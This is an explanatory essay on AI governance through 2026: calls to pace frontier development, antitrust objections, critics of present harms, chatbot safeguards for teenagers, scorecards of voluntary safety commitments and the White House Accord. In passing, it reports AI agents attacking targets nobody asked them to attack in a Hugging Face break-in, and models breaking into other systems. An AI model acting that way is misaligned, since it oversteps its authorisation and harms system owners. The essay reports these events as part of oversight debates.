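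The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death, but acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week of testing could easily miss that kind of fault. People with no view on superintelligence can object to a launch date chosen to upstage a competitor, whatever the court decides.

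Competition puts pressure on developers, but it doesn't determine every decision, and developers do sometimes wait. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

### The 2026 push to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of frontier developers, had 1,171 signatures in late July 2026, and more employees signed later. Its signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

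The statement asks for help developing ways to slow down, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but the option of one, with a third party to support it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment added to the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which could describe the two-developer game.

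Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an immediate slowdown for two reasons. AI was now speeding up AI development, and in the Hugging Face break-in a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal judgement extrapolated from a real break-in.

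Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if developers used them for alignment research. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
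3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Endorsing a slower pace for the whole industry is easier than slowing down, because a company doesn't have to change anything until the others agree on terms. Experts surveyed in 2023 had given only weak support to some measures that laboratories would have to take towards one another.

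In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning some of this into law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposal's five headings don't mention discrimination or other present harms, but the required testing and audits could cover them if legislators chose.

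The November essay also defends what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is an anecdote from someone with a company to promote, but if it's true, being careful sometimes helps a company enough to make up for the effort. Amodei admits to a tension, though, because the method works best for the company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

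### "China won't slow down"

The game also shows why people object that a slowdown would help China. If only developer A is charged 1.5 for rushing, A is careful whatever B does, and B still rushes. A then gets 1 and B gets 4, whereas each got 2 before the charge. If A is American and B is Chinese, the rule has halved the American developer's payoff and doubled the Chinese developer's, and the world still has a rushed model.

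Amodei proposes slowing down without giving up the American lead. Anthropic wants the United States to stop selling the most advanced chips to China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. American companies could then slow down and stay ahead, but only if the slowdown is shorter than their lead. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, they may need China to slow down as well. Chip restrictions could make that harder to negotiate, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity always increases risk.

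Nolan reports that some experts favour something like nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and ways to verify them. Verification is probably harder for AI, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, whereas a missile silo is visible from above. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

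The objection is much weaker against ordinary precautions. Spending two more weeks testing how a chatbot answers suicidal users won't decide a contest between countries, and the American companies that cut such tests are usually trying to beat each other.

### "This is collusion"

Competitors who agree to produce less are usually breaking the law. In the game, two developers who agree to be careful each increase their payoff from 2 to 3, but two shops that agree to raise their prices could gain just as much. Whether an agreement is a safety measure or a cartel depends on how it affects everyone else, because the companies can gain from either. Askell and colleagues similarly note that price wars hurt companies but help their customers.

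Courts would be suspicious of a joint pause under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. They weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a formal pause could be condemned outright too. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A court might not accept safety as a defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

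A company could avoid the legal problem by pausing on its own, but Felstead thinks this would achieve little. The 2023 open letter asked every laboratory to pause, and none did.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit concerns possible harm to paying subscribers from slower improvements. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google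 DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

Legal uncertainty may already have limited safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only released ones. An article in Lawfare suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. Companies can ask the authorities for advice in advance, but Just Security points out that an answer often takes months.

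Some lawyers think antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies do. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law offers several routes to it. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. It claims only that there is a reasonable argument for courts to weigh such a rule instead of condemning it automatically.

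Felstead's preferred solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a set danger threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would also move the decision from the companies to elected legislators, but Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

### "The leaders want to stay in the lead"

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though he was giving a personal opinion and named no company, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Critics fear that new rules will keep challengers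 out while the exemption lets established companies stop competing with each other.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that others in the administration shared Ferguson's suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a way to structure AI safety talks.

A rule can be a good idea even if a company profits from it, so much depends on how the rule is designed. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would bind the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up. An expensive licence for every developer would favour the leaders, because Anthropic can afford a large compliance department and a start-up can't. A critic of concentrated power could consistently support the limit and oppose the licence.

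The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that commercial races make AI more dangerous but doesn't want the companies to police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay proposing to slow the race. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay the share sale.

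Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the government supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company may embarrass it by reporting that it is rushing, but can't penalize it.

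## What does engaging critics of present harms involve?

Critics of present harms rarely get as much access to a company as embedded evaluators do, and a developer can listen to them without changing anything. The results of engagement depend on what the critics want and how much say they get.

### What the critics argue

The best-known statement of their case is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which questioned the rush to build ever larger language models. Developers train these models on text from the internet, and some people write far more of it than others. About two thirds of Reddit's US users were men, for example, and women made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Filtering can make this worse, because a list of banned words may remove pages where gay and transgender people discuss their lives. The datasets had also become too large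 to document properly, and training used a lot of energy.

The title "Stochastic Parrots" refers to the paper's claim that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the text more than they should. The claim about meaning looks much weaker now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But the paper's warning about readers and its objections about data and energy don't depend on that claim.

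Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until leaving in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes this as a firing, while Google said it had accepted a resignation. Gebru now runs an independent research institute. In an interview with Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026), Gebru called the AI field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained of poor documentation and of models tested on their own training data. People who worry about long-term risk make the same complaint about testing.

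They disagree about superintelligence. Gebru argues that company leaders market unreliable products as all-knowing and lobby to regulate themselves to escape liability under existing laws, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or whose values AI should follow. They also argued that the public should debate whether to build powerful AI systems at all. These questions would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because a perfectly obedient model would also obey a government that wanted to spy on its citizens.

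MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, the October 2026 letter with 84 mainly global-majority signatories, welcomes the alarm among AI company leaders and employees. But the signatories want that alarm to reinforce, rather than displace, attention to harms that others have documented for years. These include biased outputs, surveillance, unlawful military uses, environmental damage and the exploitation of data workers, the people who label and filter training material. The signatories ask governments to base AI rules on international human rights law and to write them through open, democratic processes. They prefer several overlapping initiatives to one treaty and one global regulator.

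The signatories also warn against letting urgency limit who is included, which is hard to reconcile with some long-term forecasts. Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months, and agreeing on an agenda for an open international process can easily take longer than that. Someone who expects slower progress loses much less by waiting. A partial answer is to start with rules that legislators can tighten or relax later, and to continue the wider consultation in the meantime.

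Discussions of "present harms" can also leave people out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither a focus on extinction nor one on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to the global South. Its example is the spread of misinformation in Kenya, which was already serious before large language models.

### A say in the project, or an end to it

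Some critics want influence over how companies build AI. Evan Greer directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI surveillance. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer dismisses the idea that industry leaders are the best people to write AI policy, but believes their warnings that the technology is dangerous. Greer wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid rules that undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

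Other critics reject the project. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Its July 2026 episode, *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?*, attacked talk of "responsible use" and "harm reduction" in schools, which they see as a way of making classroom automation look inevitable. A month later, Bender (2026) urged readers to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. A critic with this view has good reason to turn down a seat on a developer's advisory panel, because joining would lend a respected name to a product the critic wants gone.

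Developers can still learn from people who won't work with them, because a fault report is just as useful when it comes from someone who hates the product. They can also make the product easy to refuse. The newsletter of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 has advised patients not to let their doctors record them. A clinic that readily accepts this refusal probably does more for these critics than it could by inviting them to a workshop.

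Critics' views on extinction risk don't reliably predict how strict the restrictions they support will be. On 29 September 2026, civil society groups called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports more than 60 signatories. They work on issues such as labour rights, racial justice and surveillance, but they also cite experts' warnings of an existential threat. Amodei talks about catastrophe far more often but opposes a pause.

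The moratorium would be conditional. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints the five conditions for lifting it:

- independent assessment of advanced models before release, with working shutdown mechanisms;
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests;
- human rights and environmental checks, with civil and criminal liability for executives;
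- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Several of these are stronger versions of practices that both camps already support.

### From being told to being able to refuse

In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein put consultation in the middle and called it tokenism when officials don't have to act on what they hear. The same ranking applies to participation in decisions about AI.

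Developers and employers can at least inform people. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many had broken it, and a rejected candidate couldn't tell whether a particular employer had.

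Developers can also consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic decided how much of the public's input to use in its products. It didn't release the experimental model, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

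Affected people can have more influence if they help choose what to test. For *WinoQueer* (2023), Felkner, Chang and colleagues surveyed LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes they faced and turned the answers into a test for language models. Most of the models they tested were considerably biased. Further training on text written by members of the community reduced the bias more than training on news articles about the community. However, no developer had to use the test or the further training.

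A few groups of workers can refuse their employers' terms on AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. They succeeded because studios needed their scripts. ProPublica's newsroom staff walked out for 24 hours in April 2026 after managers refused to rule out AI-related layoffs.

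Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that Gebru holds up as a model, recorded Māori speakers, built its own speech recognition tools, and refused to sell the recordings, which AI companies want. But a community can withhold only the data it holds, and OpenAI could still train its Whisper speech model on Māori audio from the internet.

Most people harmed by AI have neither a union nor a valuable dataset. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public needs ways to challenge AI decisions collectively, to guard against mistaken and arbitrary ones. People denied benefits by a faulty system could then challenge it together, even if nobody had consulted them about building it.

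### Participation washing

Participation washing means involving the public to make a decision look legitimate when the participants had no real influence on it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned about this and noted that millions of people already take part in AI development without credit, by labelling data or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots.

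*Going public* (Groves, 2023) reports that major AI companies increasingly call for participation and that some have hired staff to organise it. A related paper by Groves and colleagues, based on 12 interviews with industry practitioners and other experts, found that these efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide anything. Some of the practitioners worried about exploiting the people they consulted.

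The simplest test for participation washing is whether the participants changed any decision. Anthropic's exercise only just passes. It also matters whether the organisers published their reasons for rejecting advice, whether participants were free to object in public, and whether the organisers consulted them while the project could still be cancelled. Someone who thinks an employer shouldn't use a hiring tool at all has little use for an invitation to suggest improvements to it.

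Amsterdam's welfare office developed an algorithm called Smart Check to select benefit applications for investigation, and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients. The council opposed the system, but the city tested it on real applications anyway. The 2023 trial showed that the algorithm was still biased, so the city dropped it. This case is hard to judge. Going ahead despite the council's objection looks like participation washing, but the city had tried to remove the bias, acted on the trial's result and later let journalists examine the model. It probably wouldn't have done these things if it had only wanted cover. Still, the council could have saved the city the expense of the project if it had had the power to veto it.

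### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The digital rights organisation Access Now complains in its *UN Global Digital Compact* that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks" drains regulators' energy. Bristow and colleagues record related complaints, for instance that the camp focused on long-term risk is better at recruiting students and at getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. These complaints concern different resources, and evidence about one may reveal little about the others.

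Public concern is the best studied. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and half of the second sample was British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

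In the third and largest experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted *p*-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

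| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
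| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the effects would be negative, but only one of the seven is. That result just missed significance, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the third experiment's impact rating, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that experiment. But each person in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while everyone in the third rated all of them and no participants were British.

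So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation, though years of them might have a different effect. More importantly, a participant could rate every risk a ten, but a foundation has a limited budget, a legislature has time for only so many bills, and a doctoral student usually writes one thesis. Even if the public worries about every risk, the people who control these resources still have to choose which ones to address.

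The available evidence doesn't show a sudden loss of funding for groups working on AI's present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini. In August 2023, months after the letters about pausing AI and extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and the public interest. Nobody knows whether these groups would have received more if extinction hadn't been in the news. But much of the money for existential risk came from donors already committed to that cause, who might never have given it to work on discrimination.

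Governments have given critics more reason to worry. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects linked to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed in a similar way, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, although its duties for the most capable models are in force. In each case an institution moved away from present harms, but fear of extinction may have had little to do with the British renaming or the EU delay. The British government was emphasising crime and national security, and supporters of the EU delay cited late technical standards and the burden on business.

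Policymakers can address both present harms and long-term risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. In 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within about two weeks of each other.

There is even less evidence about research. The two research communities rarely write papers together, but this doesn't show what either would have studied if the other hadn't existed.

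### Chatbots and young people

The two camps in the dispute that led to SB 243 ended up wanting many of the same things. Critics of present harms saw the problem first. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper warned that people read understanding into fluent text, and Weidinger's classification of language model harms, also from 2021, included the danger of trusting a humanlike chatbot too much. Both papers identified part of the danger before ChatGPT existed, though neither predicted that teenagers would confide in chatbots about suicide.

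In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried a chatbot called Tessa on the website of America's National Eating Disorders Association. Tessa recommended cutting calories and weighing oneself every week, which can be dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell spotted the problem immediately from experience of the illness. A staff member publicly called Maxwell's account a lie, but the association withdrew the chatbot after seeing screenshots of the conversation.

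The cases that changed the law involved deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and parents testified to the US Senate the following month.

By then people concerned with long-term risk had joined in. Encode, a youth-led group, had written a letter with the Future of Life Institute in 2023 on present and future harms. In January 2025 Encode and two other organisations complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the companion app Replika, accusing it of encouraging emotional dependence. Encode then co-sponsored SB 53. In June 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on extinction, suggested to the New York Times that OpenAI might have primed ChatGPT to go along with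 users' delusions by optimising it for engagement.

Children's advocates and people worried about losing control of AI both want tests before release, a response to signs of suicidal thinking, and limits on what a chatbot will do with a child, but for different reasons. The advocates see a company selling an unsafe product to minors, while the second group sees a developer that can't make its model behave reliably over a long conversation, even when failure brings terrible publicity.

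Developers and lawmakers introduced several such safeguards within a few months:

| When it took effect | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's, set limits and receive alerts about possible self-harm |
| November 2025 | New York State | Companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they are not human |
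| November 2025 | Character.AI | Under-18s can no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters |
| January 2026 | California | SB 243 requires similar suicide protocols, plus break reminders for minors and measures against sexual content |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter limits if so |

Most of these changes came after lawsuits, hearings and bad publicity. OpenAI set out its plan for parental controls about a week after the Raine family sued. Researchers had published their warnings four years earlier, and the companies could have acted on them then, with far less harm to everyone.

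The agreement also has limits. On the day California's governor signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things, because he feared it would amount to a total ban. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to age checks because a company can't reliably identify children without collecting information about adults too. Someone who campaigns against surveillance would see this as a present harm as well, since an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager may have to submit a selfie or an identity document to get full access back.

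## Do developers do what they have endorsed?

OpenAI and Character.AI tightened their safeguards for teenagers under pressure from lawsuits and lawmakers. But developers have also made many safety promises in advance, and some are specific enough for outsiders to check.

### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They said they would keep these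 promises until regulations covered the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

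The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The table shows some of the practices that companies followed most and least.

| Practice | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Describing what the model can do | 16 |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 |
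| Listing inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Sharing safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with a government | 2 |
| Red-teaming for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority | 2 |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
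| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The most common practices are cheap or help sell the product. For example, a company that describes its model's abilities is also advertising the model. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, but fewer than half belonged to a forum that clearly shared information about risks.

The eight companies whose models generate sound or images averaged 84% on the commitment to label that output. The average across all companies was 92%, the highest of the eight commitments, but it is inflated because companies without such models passed automatically.

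Protecting model weights had the lowest average score. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other results. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not have been higher than about 21%.

These scores measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A company could protect its weights very well and say nothing about it, partly because details would help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

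It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

At least one of the low scores would now be higher. In the study, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US government test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to share early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. At least four of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments therefore now have such agreements, not counting xAI, which never signed.

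### Two other scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts gave eight companies US-style letter grades. The best overall grade was C+. No company got more than a D for "existential safety", which covers whether it has a credible plan for controlling the very powerful AI it hopes to build. People who doubt that such AI is coming may not care about that grade, but the index also covers current harms.

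The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities who believe the public needs more information to hold AI companies to account. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each listed item they disclose about how they built a model, how the model behaves and how people use it. In December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 for a partly different group in 2024. The researchers had also changed many of the questions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies became more secretive.

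| Company | 2023 commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 46 |
| Google | 77% | C | 41 |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | Not scored |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded | 39 |
| Meta | 67% | D | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | Not graded | 95 |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | 14 |

A company's rank depends heavily on what the scorers ask. IBM scored in the middle on the White House commitments but far ahead of everyone else on transparency. OpenAI had the highest score in the first column and one of the lower scores in the last.

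The first and last columns also aren't fully independent, because two of the four researchers on the commitments study work on the Transparency Index. The two 2025 indices come from people with more varied views. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", worked on the Transparency Index, while the Future of Life Institute, which produces the other index, takes the risk of extinction very seriously. Both indices put xAI and Meta well behind Anthropic.

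None of the three scorecards measures how well people oversee everyday automated decisions, and companies can score well on all three without giving critics any influence. Testing and public reporting are easier to score because they usually produce a document.

Promises with a deadline are even easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, said it would finish within three months, and published the final version that August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and said the first version was experimental. A safety report is less useful to customers who have already been using the model for weeks.

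### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a new set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document sets out four layers of control. The document gives no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

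| What each company should have | First deadlines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can delay a release |
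| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Whether the public will see any of the reports |

The controls should cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems, as several companies' models had done that summer. The Accord doesn't list discrimination, privacy or the protection of children among the risks, though they were part of the 2023 commitments. The auditors could still look into them, but the Accord doesn't require it.

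A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a reason to expose each other's lapses, but they may not learn of them, because the reports go to each company's own board.

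The value of the outside audits depends heavily on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then declare that they work. One company could also keep its promise with a thorough audit while another keeps the same promise with a superficial one. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but the Accord does leave these gaps.

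After the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work with the industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which agreed on the December deadlines with the companies. Its announced purpose was to "ensure US lead in AI", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). An official responsible for that lead may be reluctant to press an American company to finish an audit whose result could delay its next model.

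Apart from OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, it is too early to judge whether companies will keep their word, because the first deadlines fall at the end of December.

The Accord allows that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But on the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required reviews of AI models.

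### A testing framework the public can't read

The federal government also tests models before release under a separate arrangement. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It also directs agencies to develop tests of hacking ability and set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for the review. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security instead of wider concerns about AI safety.

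Officials finished a framework for these reviews by the order's 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it at the White House on 4 August. The administration had no plans to publish it, so only the companies it chose to brief would know the details (*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Fortune, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained about this. *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (Semafor) points out that a developer that wasn't at the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

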